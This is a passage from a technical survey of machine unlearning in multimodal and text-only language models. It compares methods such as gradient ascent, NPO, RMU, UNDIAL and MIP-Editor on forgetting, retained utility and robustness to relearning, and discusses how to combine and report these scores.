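Gradient ascent and NPO stay close to the diagonal of equal damage even after tuning, and on Qwen they are almost exactly on it. RMU and gradient difference, which use retain examples, are far from the diagonal. Training on the retained facts explains part of gradient difference's advantage, but the methods differ too much for equal damage to be a general rule.

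Kwon, Yun and Kim (2026) examined the same conflict for copyright in *Erase Persona, Forget Lore*. A rights holder wants a character gone, and the company running the model wants everything else to keep working. The researchers built a benchmark, CoVUBench, with 20 invented characters and logos and 2,420 question-answer pairs. They taught these to LLaVA-1.5-7B, then used five methods to unlearn 5% of the training data.

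Forgetting is the percentage of key terms missing from the model's answers about the target, first on the training questions and then on new pictures and wordings. For retained material, the table gives the percentage of key terms present and the ROUGE-L overlap with the reference answers. The last column averages accuracy on POPE and MMBench.

| Method | Forgotten | Forgotten, new questions | Retained terms | Retained wording | General |
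|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.1 | 1.1 | 99.9 | 78.2 | 73.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 82.1 | 86.4 | 93.6 | 50.5 | 74.5 |
| KL minimization | 72.1 | 73.1 | 95.1 | 51.6 | 74.8 |
| NPO | 42.5 | 39.2 | 98.1 | 60.9 | 78.3 |
| DPO | 11.3 | 10.2 | 98.5 | 72.0 | 79.5 |
| Gradient difference | 7.5 | 10.7 | 98.5 | 53.8 | 78.2 |

Kwon, Yun and Kim conclude that methods either erase the content and ruin the model or keep the model and fail to erase. Their scores support this conclusion with a 20% forget set, but only a milder one with a 5% set. At 5%, the model still gave 93.6% of the retained terms after gradient ascent, and its general accuracy didn't fall. Its wording overlap dropped by 28 points, but gradient difference lost 24 points while removing almost nothing, so forgetting alone doesn't explain the drop. At 20%, gradient ascent, KL minimization and NPO erased the target completely,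 but both retained scores fell to zero. DPO and gradient difference preserved utility but failed to forget the target.

The researchers suspect that DPO and gradient difference taught the model to refuse. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the scores, because a refusal contains none of the key terms and would count as forgetting.

The CoVUBench experiment also used one learning rate for all five methods. Chew and colleagues ran gradient difference on the same base model at that rate, and it reduced the average forget score from 60.6 to 1.7. The two experiments used different data and LoRA settings, and only one dealt with knowledge from pre-training. The failure on CoVUBench is therefore weak evidence about what gradient difference can do elsewhere.

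### What the model learns to say instead

A request to forget Salo's job doesn't specify what the model should answer when someone asks about it. *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multi-Modal LLM Unlearning* (Gu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the conflict to this gap. Gradient ascent pushes the model away from the old answer without giving it a new one to learn, and can end in collapse. Other methods supply a supervision target, which is an answer or a set of word probabilities for the model to imitate.

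On Gemma4-E4B, Gu and colleagues measured how much private information each of these targets contained and how far the target was from the original model's predictions. They measured the information by training a fresh model on the target and testing what that model learned about the people to be forgotten, and the distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Refusals contained little private information but were far from the original predictions. UNDIAL only adjusts the model's own predictions, and ASU blurs the model's attention over its input. Both produced targets that stayed close to the original predictions but kept much of the private information.

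They then varied the strength of UNDIAL and ASU. The table gives the percentage of image questions for which the answer contained the correct private detail.

| Method and strength | Forget | Retain |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL, 4 | 71.4 | 80.0 |
| UNDIAL, 10 | 34.0 | 76.5 |
| UNDIAL, 22 | 31.1 | 62.3 |
| ASU, weakest setting | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| ASU, medium setting | 26.3 | 57.6 |
| ASU, next setting up | 0.0 | 17.2 |

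The amount of retained knowledge lost per point of forgetting changes as unlearning gets stronger. Raising UNDIAL's strength from 4 to 10 removed 37 points of target knowledge and 3.5 points of retained knowledge. Raising it from 10 to 22 removed only 3 more points of target knowledge but 14 more points of retained knowledge. A developer who sees only the strongest setting would overestimate how much retained knowledge the model lost in the first 37 points of forgetting.

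Gu and colleagues' own method, FPD, starts from the original model's predictions and switches off the strongest internal activations that the picture or the relevant names produce. For text questions, it then restores the original predictions at the positions of names and other key details in the answer. Without this last step, the target was almost three times as far from the original predictions, and accuracy on retained text questions fell from 63.3% to 58.4%. Forgetting was also slightly worse, so this loss of accuracy was avoidable.

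FPD still removed much of the knowledge it was meant to retain. On Gemma4-E4B, it cut correct details on image questions from 84.3% to 6.3% for the forget set, but also from 83.1% to 57.8% for the retain set. In the same comparison, gradient difference reduced both to zero, and the model's replies averaged 0.4 out of 10 for coherence. Gradient difference had forgotten too little on CoVUBench, and this contrast again suggests that the settings and data matter as much as the choice of method.

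### Robustness against utility

A model that can't answer anything will resist every attempt to recover a fact, which helps gradient ascent get a high robustness score in Chen, He and colleagues' comparison. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reports extreme cases in a one-billion-parameter text-only model, where three crude rules for deleting 3% of the weights in certain layers reduced utility to zero. The model's extraction score, which measures how little of an answer it needs to see before it completes the rest exactly, was 0.033 both before and after further training on retained data. A model that needs the first 3 of 10 tokens scores 0.7.

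The next table shows what happened to models that still worked, or partly worked, after one epoch of training on the forget and retain data together. The scores are averages over three forget set sizes.

| Model | Utility, unlearned | Extraction, unlearned | Extraction, retrained | Utility, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only reference | 0.596 | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.597 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.199 | 0.086 | 0.401 | 0.598 |
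| RMU | 0.561 | 0.105 | 0.742 | 0.601 |
| FRP, gentler | 0.494 | 0.099 | 0.201 | 0.526 |
| FRP, stronger | 0.384 | 0.055 | 0.104 | 0.463 |

RMU kept nearly all the utility, but the target answers came back quickly. Gradient ascent badly damaged the model, and later training restored its abilities and the target answers together, so partial damage offers little protection. FRP, the method proposed by Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, permanently zeroes weights that matter more to the forget data than to the retain data. It resisted recovery much better but lost more utility.

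An attacker's training updates each weight in a linear layer in proportion to the signal coming into it. If unlearning changes a weight that receives a signal when the model processes Salo's profile but none when it processes retained data, training on retained data can't undo the change, and other answers should suffer little harm. An attacker who has Salo's profile can still reactivate the weight. In practice, nearly every weight is used for both kinds of data to some degree, so FRP can't avoid damage altogether.

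Further training doesn't always reverse unlearning that preserves utility. On a three-billion-parameter model, NPO left utility at 0.663, about the same as the reference, and training on retained data alone raised extraction only from 0.082 to 0.108. Adding the forget data raised it to 0.281. Quantization can also reverse small edits without any training, as text-only work found for methods that protect utility.

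Gu and colleagues tested the conflict in a multimodal model with three kinds of attack. They rewrote questions as adversarial prompts, put the questions into images of typed text, and sampled five answers to each question. An attack succeeded if the answer contained the correct private detail. The harmonic score combines general accuracy with 100 minus the average attack success rate. The results here are for Gemma4-E4B with a 5% forget set.

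| Method | Adversarial prompts | Typed image | Any of five answers | General accuracy | Harmonic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.4% | 29.4% | 85.4% | 46.5% | 37.28 |
| UNDIAL | 37.3% | 18.3% | 55.9% | 42.3% | 50.79 |
| Refusal training | 12.4% | 8.0% | 11.1% | 35.1% | 50.71 |
| FPD | 8.2% | 9.2% | 16.0% | 39.8% | 55.16 |

UNDIAL and refusal training have almost equal harmonic scores, although one preserves more general ability and the other protects the private details better. FPD scores highest, at 55.16. The scale runs to 100, but a perfectly robust model that kept all of the original's general accuracy would score only 63.5. A model that leaked nothing and got 25% on the general benchmarks by guessing would score 40, higher than the original. A harmonic mean therefore doesn't fully exclude collapsed models when the utility test allows guessing.

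Text-only studies report the same conflict. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), the method with the best forgetting (93.0%) and strong resistance to recovery (87.1%) halved the model's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) also found that stronger unlearning made forgetting more robust and lowered utility. But much of that robustness may have come from a general loss of ability, because all six unlearned models scored between 25% and 30% on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test on which guessing gives 25% and the original model scored 57%.

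Even removing the information completely doesn't guarantee that a model will resist tampering. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives mathematical examples in which a model contains no information about the excluded data and still acquires the missing behaviour in a single training step. How fast a model learns a behaviour depends on its weights and the attacker's training procedure, as well as on the information it already contains.

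### What cheaper methods give up

Skipping the retain data makes unlearning much faster, but gradient ascent's place on the diagonal shows that it can also reduce retained utility. The choice of retain data matters too. *ASRU* (2026), which proposes a method for steering a model towards refusals, used retained examples that resemble the forget set. On Qwen3-VL-8B, replacing all of them with noise cut the retained score from 0.54 to 0.30 and the score on real people from 0.40 to 0.24. The forget score also fell, from 0.40 to 0.29, which someone looking only at that score could mistake for better unlearning.

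A developer can also save computation by editing without first locating the target knowledge. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested how this affects MIP-Editor on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, measuring accuracy on image questions.

| Version | Forget | Retain |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 39.2% | 37.7% |
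| Full method | 4.8% | 58.2% |
| Cruder choice of neurons | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Edit the whole model | 8.0% | 14.7% |

All three versions nearly eliminated correct answers about the targets, so only the retained questions distinguish them. The full method gains 20 points on those questions, at least partly because it trains on the retain set. The cruder version's forgetting score looks better, but its model could no longer answer questions. However, the full method has to score the candidate neurons in each layer before editing.

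Skipping the search for settings saves the most runs but leaves a method's position on Chew and colleagues' plot largely to chance. Some robustness checks can be sped up with less risk. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues compute a score from the weight changes. On their smallest model, this took 25 seconds, while the shortest relearning attack took about half an hour. Across 30 working models, higher scores were associated with less recovery (a rank correlation of −0.78). The score distinguishes poorly between methods that make small changes everywhere, such as NPO and RMU, so it can help a developer choose which models to attack but can't replace the attack.

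### Which conflicts look inherent

Some requests contradict each other. If the model must forget that Salo lives in Tampere and still list every piano tuner in Tampere, no method can satisfy both, and the developer has to decide which request takes precedence.

Even when the requests are compatible, some loss seems likely if a method starts from existing weights and the knowledge came from pre-training. Nobody has established how large that loss must be. Sarwar and colleagues note that most multimodal methods are heuristic and lack formal guarantees. Kwon, Kim and colleagues call the trade-off inherent, but their evidence comes from five methods trained at one learning rate. Newer methods have improved on the older trade-offs. Li, Yao and colleagues claim this for R-MUSE, which nearly halved accuracy on the forget set and left retained accuracy unchanged. *Visual-Noise Guided In-Context Distillation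 for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* reports that its method cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's ROUGE-L on the forget set from 0.571 to 0.200 and did much less damage than gradient-based methods.

Part of the conflict in such comparisons also arises because both papers plot forgetting against utility and treat more forgetting as always better. A developer who stopped once forgetting matched the retain-only reference would need to change the model less and could expect a smaller loss of utility.

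Collapsed models score high on robustness because of a fault in the test, which a minimum utility score can fix. Facts return quickly after small edits at least partly, it seems, because present methods are weak, since FRP resisted their return much better with a moderate loss of utility. One limit will remain, because even the retain-only reference can learn Salo's address if it is trained on it.

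Checking retained knowledge will always take some computation, since a method can't protect answers that nobody has examined. But searches could be shorter than they are now, because a method that worked over a wide range of settings would need fewer trials. None of the experiments here suggests that such a method would have to forget less or do more damage.

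## Comparing methods across all dimensions

A developer with scores for forgetting, utility and robustness still has to choose one method for Henrik Salo's request, and reasonable ways of combining the scores lead to different choices. Chen and colleagues' comparison of ten methods on MLLMU-Bench, where 10% of the people were to be forgotten, provides a complete example.

All three scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Forget quality is the five-part average described in the section on measuring forgetting. Model utility is the average of two scores, one on questions about retained people and celebrities and the other on seven general benchmarks. Robustness averages three groups of tests: weight changes and probes, changes to the question or picture, and membership inference. Chen and colleagues report the arithmetic means in the table, and the harmonic means are calculated from their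 rounded scores.

| Model | Forget quality | Utility | Robustness | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.760 | 0.647 | 0.589 |
| MIP-Editor | 0.717 | 0.451 | 0.773 | 0.647 | 0.612 |
| UNDIAL | 0.722 | 0.454 | 0.745 | 0.640 | 0.609 |
| Retain-only reference | 0.696 | 0.444 | 0.776 | 0.638 | 0.603 |
| RMU | 0.707 | 0.428 | 0.760 | 0.632 | 0.592 |
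| MMUnlearner | 0.739 | 0.411 | 0.745 | 0.632 | 0.585 |
| NPO | 0.749 | 0.382 | 0.757 | 0.630 | 0.569 |
| MANU | 0.684 | 0.439 | 0.758 | 0.627 | 0.593 |
| Fine-tuned, before unlearning | 0.687 | 0.421 | 0.759 | 0.622 | 0.583 |
| KL minimization | 0.694 | 0.391 | 0.767 | 0.617 | 0.566 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.774 | 0.066 | 0.881 | 0.574 | 0.171 |
| SMFA | 0.712 | 0.148 | 0.778 | 0.546 | 0.318 |

### Arithmetic and harmonic means

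Gradient difference and MIP-Editor tie at 0.647 because the arithmetic mean weights every dimension equally. Gradient difference scores 0.064 higher on forget quality, but 0.051 lower on utility and 0.013 lower on robustness, which together cancel its lead.

A high score on one dimension can also offset a very low one on another. Gradient ascent cut utility from 0.421 to 0.066, but its gains on other dimensions left its mean only 0.048 below the untouched model's. The final score in SemEval-2025 Task 4, a text-only unlearning competition, had the same weakness. It was a plain average of a task score, a membership-inference score and MMLU accuracy, according to *iShumei-Chinchunmei at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025). *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) reports the highest task score, 0.964, with a seven-billion-parameter model, but the model's MMLU accuracy fell from 0.509 to 0.275, close to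 guessing. That drop lowers a three-part average by only 0.078.

The harmonic mean punishes a weak score much more. For forget quality $F$, utility $U$ and robustness $R$ it is

$$H = \frac{3}{1/F + 1/U + 1/R}.$$

*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) uses the harmonic mean, $H$, so that a method can't hide a low score on one dimension behind a high score on another. For gradient ascent, $1/U$ is 15.2 and the other two reciprocals add only 2.4, so $H = 3/17.6 = 0.171$. MIP-Editor has the highest harmonic mean at 0.612, UNDIAL follows at 0.609, and gradient difference drops to fifth.

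But the harmonic mean introduces weights that nobody chose. It is most sensitive to the lowest score, which is utility for every model here. For gradient difference, an extra 0.01 of utility raises the harmonic mean almost four times as much as an extra 0.01 of forget quality. Utility is low partly because some benchmarks are hard (no model scores above 11% on VizWiz), so replacing a hard benchmark with an easy one would change the weights even if the developer's priorities stayed the same.

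The choice of mean makes an even larger difference to the results of Dorna and colleagues, who combined memorisation, privacy and utility scores for text-only models. Gradient difference scored 0.97 for removing memorised answers and 0.79 for utility, but only 0.003 for privacy, because the model had forgotten so much that it no longer behaved like the retain-only reference. Its harmonic mean was 0.009, the lowest of the eight methods, whereas the arithmetic mean of the same scores would be 0.588, the second highest.

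*OFMU* (2025) divides each score by the best value that any method in the comparison achieved, and then averages the results. For the ten methods here, this rule breaks the tie in favour of MIP-Editor, 0.930 to 0.915. Removing gradient ascent from the table would raise both scores by almost 0.04, because the best robustness score would fall from 0.881 to 0.778. These scores therefore can't be compared between papers that include different methods.

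### The Pareto front

One method dominates another if it scores at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one. Gradient difference dominates NPO, and MIP-Editor dominates RMU, MANU and KL minimization. The six methods that no other method dominates form the Pareto front: gradient difference, MIP-Editor, UNDIAL, MMUnlearner, gradient ascent and SMFA. A developer can set the dominated methods aside without deciding how to weight the dimensions, because no weighted average with positive weights would rank any of them first.

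The front can include broken models, though. Gradient ascent is on it because it has the highest robustness, but that robustness is high because the model can hardly answer. SMFA is on the front because only gradient ascent is more robust. The SMFA model still answered some questions about retained people, but it scored 6% on one general benchmark and zero on the other six.

Small differences can also decide which methods are on the front. MMUnlearner is there because its utility is 0.011 higher than that of gradient difference, which beats it on the other two scores.

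### A minimum for utility

A utility floor removes collapsed models before the comparison. If the floor is 90% of the retain-only reference's utility, a method needs a utility of at least $0.9 \times 0.444 = 0.3996$. Gradient ascent, SMFA, NPO and KL minimization fall below this floor. Of the six methods that pass, MIP-Editor dominates RMU and MANU, which leaves gradient difference, UNDIAL, MMUnlearner and MIP-Editor.

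Gradient difference passes the utility floor by 0.0004. The published percentages are consistent with general benchmarks of 50 questions each. If so, one more wrong answer on any of them would lower the method's utility by 0.0014 and disqualify it. A floor at 95% would leave only UNDIAL and MIP-Editor on the front, while one at 85% would leave the same four methods as before. Reporting which methods remain at two or three floors would show readers how much the result depends on the exact limit.

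Averaging the two halves of utility can also hide a large loss in one of them. Based on the published scores, gradient difference gets about 0.53 on the general benchmarks, close to the reference's 0.54, but about 0.27 on retained people and celebrities, only 76% of the reference's 0.35. If a method must keep at least 90% of the reference score on each half, only UNDIAL, MIP-Editor and MANU pass, and MIP-Editor dominates MANU.

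Including collapsed models in averages can also distort comparisons between groups of methods. Chen and colleagues report that six methods adapted from text-only work average 0.623 overall, compared with 0.613 for four methods designed for MLLMs. Without gradient ascent and SMFA, the averages are 0.633 and 0.635, so the adapted methods no longer have an advantage.

Gu and colleagues applied an informal minimum for retained knowledge when they excluded gradient difference from their ranking because it had destroyed that knowledge. They also subtract accuracy on the facts to be forgotten from accuracy on the retained facts, which gives a low score both to a model that forgets nothing and to one that loses everything. On Qwen3.5-9B, the untouched model scored −0.005 and the collapsed one 0.001. Deleting every target while keeping everything else would have scored about 0.85.

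### Scoring by distance from the reference

The retain-only reference was trained without the target facts but has the other knowledge, so it should rank first when the goal is to match retraining. Here, three methods have a higher arithmetic mean than the reference. Gradient difference scores higher because it forgets more than the reference, while UNDIAL and MIP-Editor slightly exceed it on both forget quality and utility. Because retraining is the standard, these higher scores do not make the methods better than retraining.

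The untouched model, which has forgotten nothing, also scores only 0.016 below the reference, which represents the intended result (0.622 against 0.638). Gradient difference and MIP-Editor score 0.009 above the reference, more than half that gap.

Some papers score the distance to the retrained model directly. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) takes 1 minus the gap in accuracy, so that a perfect match scores 1. *AI Engram* (2026) divides the gap by the original model's gap:

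$$d = \frac{|s_u - s_r|}{|s_o - s_r|},$$

where $s_u$, $s_r$ and $s_o$ are the scores of the unlearned model, the retain-only reference and the original model. A value of 0 means a match and 1 means as far away as the original model.

Distance is useful only on a measure that separates the two reference models. The gaps in forget quality, utility and robustness add up to 0.031 for MIP-Editor and 0.049 for the untouched model, which would beat seven of the ten methods. Answer probability separates the references much better, so the table gives $d$ for that measure, with the two halves of utility calculated from the published results.

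| Model | Answer probability | Distance $d$ | Retained people and celebrities | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only reference | 0.254 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned, before unlearning | 0.499 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| MMUnlearner | 0.190 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Gradient difference | 0.168 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.345 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| UNDIAL | 0.355 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
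| MANU | 0.469 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| MIP-Editor | 0.489 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 1.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

MMUnlearner comes closest to the reference, but it fails the 90% floor for retained people, as do gradient difference and NPO. UNDIAL is the closest of the methods that pass both floors, but a user might not notice any forgetting. Its multiple-choice accuracy on the forget questions rose from 38.78% to 42.45%, and the ROUGE-L of its written answers rose from 0.242 to 0.252.

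MIP-Editor tied for first on one mean and ranked first on the other, but it barely lowered the probability of the answers it was supposed to remove. Its ROUGE-L fell to 0.217, most of the way to the reference's 0.207, which could mean that the model phrases its answers differently or withholds some of them. Its forget quality is 0.030 higher than the untouched model's. More than half of that lead comes from the KS statistic and most of the rest from the truth ratio, whose direction is in doubt. Answer probability contributes only 0.002, and the part based on accuracy and ROUGE-L lowers the score slightly. The method's high rank therefore reflects its utility and the way the score is built more than it reflects forgetting.

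*AI Engram* caps $d$ at 1, which would give gradient ascent and the untouched model the same score. An evaluator should also report the direction of the gap, so that readers can tell whether a model needs more unlearning or has already forgotten too much.

Distance scoring also requires a reference. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) calls producing one infeasible when it means repeating a large language model's pre-training. A developer may then have to rely on the utility floor and the change from the original model.

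### How the selection affects the scores

Chen and colleagues chose each method's configuration by its average of forget quality and utility on the same questions used for the scores in the main table. They warn that the published scores may therefore be too optimistic and advise against reading much into small differences.

Searching more configurations makes the best score more optimistic. If all configurations of a method were equally good and their selection scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of 3 would score about 0.008 too high on average, the best of 9 about 0.015 and the best of 27 about 0.020. MIP-Editor had 27 configurations and gradient difference had 9, so under these assumptions about 0.003 of MIP-Editor's overall score would come from its larger search, enough to break a tie.

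The selection rule also shows that some searches failed. The best gradient ascent configuration averages 0.420 on forget quality and utility, while the untouched model averages 0.554. By Chen and colleagues' rule, all three gradient ascent configurations were therefore worse than leaving the model alone, as were all nine for SMFA and all nine for KL minimization. The learning rates may explain the gradient ascent result, since the lowest one tried was $10^{-5}$, ten times the rate that Chew and colleagues' search chose for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

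The selection criteria did not include robustness. This prevents a method from being tuned to the attacks in the test, but the search may have missed a configuration with slightly lower utility and much better resistance. A developer who cares about robustness could choose the configuration using one set of attacks and report the result on a different set.

Robustness isn't independent of forget quality either. Chen and colleagues measure how much the model appears to have forgotten after quantization and relearning, rather than how much its forgetting changed. They also treat text-only questions as an attack and count forgetting on them as robustness. A method that over-forgets can therefore get credit for it under both forget quality and robustness.

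### How many runs a comparison needs

The main table gives one score per method and does not show how much scores vary between runs. If the overall scores had a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs, UNDIAL's deficit of 0.007 could easily be due to chance. An evaluator would need about 16 runs of each method for a difference of that size to reach twice its standard error.

Which part of the process the evaluator repeats also matters. In *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) trained 75 image classifiers for each of their tests and ran unlearning ten times from each classifier. For most methods, results varied more between trained models than between unlearning runs from the same model. Most papers, however, repeat only the unlearning, from a single trained model.

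With $I$ trained models and $J$ unlearning runs from each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma_{\text{train}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{unlearn}}^2}{J}\right).$$

For UNSIR, an unlearning method for classifiers, accuracy on the forgotten class had an average variance of 38.6 between trained models and 22.9 between unlearning runs from the same model. Ten runs from one trained model give a standard error of $\sqrt{38.6 + 2.29} = 6.4$ percentage points, and more runs from that model could not reduce it below $\sqrt{38.6} = 6.2$. One run from each of ten trained models gives a standard error of $\sqrt{61.5/10} = 2.5$ points.

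Training ten models costs more than training one, so Lanyon and colleagues also derive the best number of unlearning runs per trained model:

$$J = \left\lceil \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{unlearn}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2} \times \frac{\text{cost of training}}{\text{cost of unlearning and evaluation}}} \;\right\rceil.$$

If training takes four times as much compute as unlearning and evaluation, the square root with UNSIR's variances is 1.54, which rounds up to 2. For invented people, "training" means only the short fine-tuning that teaches the model about them. This took Lanyon and colleagues about ten minutes for a one-billion-parameter text-only model on TOFU.

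Some differences are large enough to detect with few runs. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a gain of 0.100 with a standard deviation of 0.003 over three seeds. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports a mean and standard deviation for each metric, such as 0.794 ± 0.008 for the ROUGE-L of retained answers. Its three runs used different seeds for both unlearning and evaluation, but the standard deviations don't capture differences between trained models.

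Comparing methods may require more runs when unlearning lasts longer. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) repeated its experiments with four seeds on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The runs stayed close for the first few steps, then steadily diverged.

### Privacy, copyright and safety

The right weights depend on what a failure would cost and who would try to cause it.

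For a privacy request like Salo's, the goal is to match a model that never saw his data, so the developer should penalise over-forgetting as well as incomplete forgetting. The evaluation should include questions with his portrait, questions with his name, and membership inference. It should also check that earlier deletions remain effective after later ones.

In a copyright dispute, the rights holder wants a character or logo removed, and the company wants to keep selling a working model. Retained utility therefore deserves more weight, particularly on similar characters that belong to someone else. Ordinary users are the main concern, so robustness to new pictures and reworded questions usually matters more than robustness to an attacker who can retrain the model, unless the company releases the weights.

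Robustness matters most when the goal is safety, because people who want dangerous instructions will keep trying to get them. Refusal may be an acceptable result, and over-forgetting does little harm unless it affects harmless questions about chemistry or security.

The following weights are only illustrations, applied to the two methods that tie when all dimensions count equally.

| Use | Forgetting | Utility | Robustness | Gradient difference | MIP-Editor |
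|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.696 | 0.686 |
| Copyright | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.586 | 0.595 |
| Safety | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.692 | 0.697 |

The privacy weights favour gradient difference even though it over-forgets, because the score always rises with more forgetting, and changing the weights doesn't fix that. Averaging over attacks is also a poor way to judge safety, since an attacker can choose whichever attack works. The attack that makes barely visible pixel changes succeeded on 67% of questions with MIP-Editor and 35% with gradient difference. A developer who judged the two methods by this attack alone would reverse the safety verdict in favour of gradient difference, although the attack also succeeded on 56% of questions with the retain-only reference.

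Weights can't make up for the wrong test data either. MLLMU-Bench contains facts about people, so it can't measure how well a method removes cartoon characters or weapon instructions. Chen and colleagues' software also supports CoVUBench for copyright and SafeEraser for safety, and developers with either aim should compare methods on the matching benchmark.

### A one-page reporting template

The template lists each dimension separately, next to the reference scores, so readers can apply their own minimum score or weights. The entries are for an invented method that has to remove information about 50 people from a model. Values after ± are standard deviations across runs.

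| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Aim | Match a retrained model; remove all facts about 50 people, by portrait and by name |
| Model and data | Seven-billion-parameter MLLM; 500 invented people; unseen pictures and reworded questions for testing |
| Reference scores | Answer probability with either input: original 0.70, retain-only 0.25, second retain-only model 0.27 |
| Forgetting | With portrait 0.31 ± 0.03, distance 0.13; with name 0.43 ± 0.04, distance 0.40; both above the reference |
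| Retained people | Accuracy 64% before, 60% ± 1 after; retain-only reference 65% |
| General ability | Average loss 1 point; largest loss 5 points, in reading text in pictures |
| Written replies | 2% garbled and 6% refusals on retained questions |
| Changed questions and pictures | Correct answers about the targets: 18%; retain-only reference 12% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | Accuracy on targets up 3 points; on retained people up 1 |
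| Relearning, 10 steps | Accuracy on targets up 15 points; retain-only reference up 7 |
| Membership inference | AUC 0.58; retain-only reference 0.55 |
| Selection | 9 configurations on separate validation questions; utility floor at 90% of the reference, then the smallest distance |
| Runs | 5 fine-tuned models, one unlearning run from each |
| Cost of one run | 2 GPU-hours on one 80 GB chip, peak memory 52 GB; one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning takes 1 GPU-hour |
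| Cost of the search | 18 GPU-hours of unlearning and 13 of evaluation, including failed runs |
| Later costs | 3 GPU-hours for the next deletion, with retests; no added delay per answer |
| Verdict | Passes the utility floor; facts remain available by name; relearns faster than the reference |
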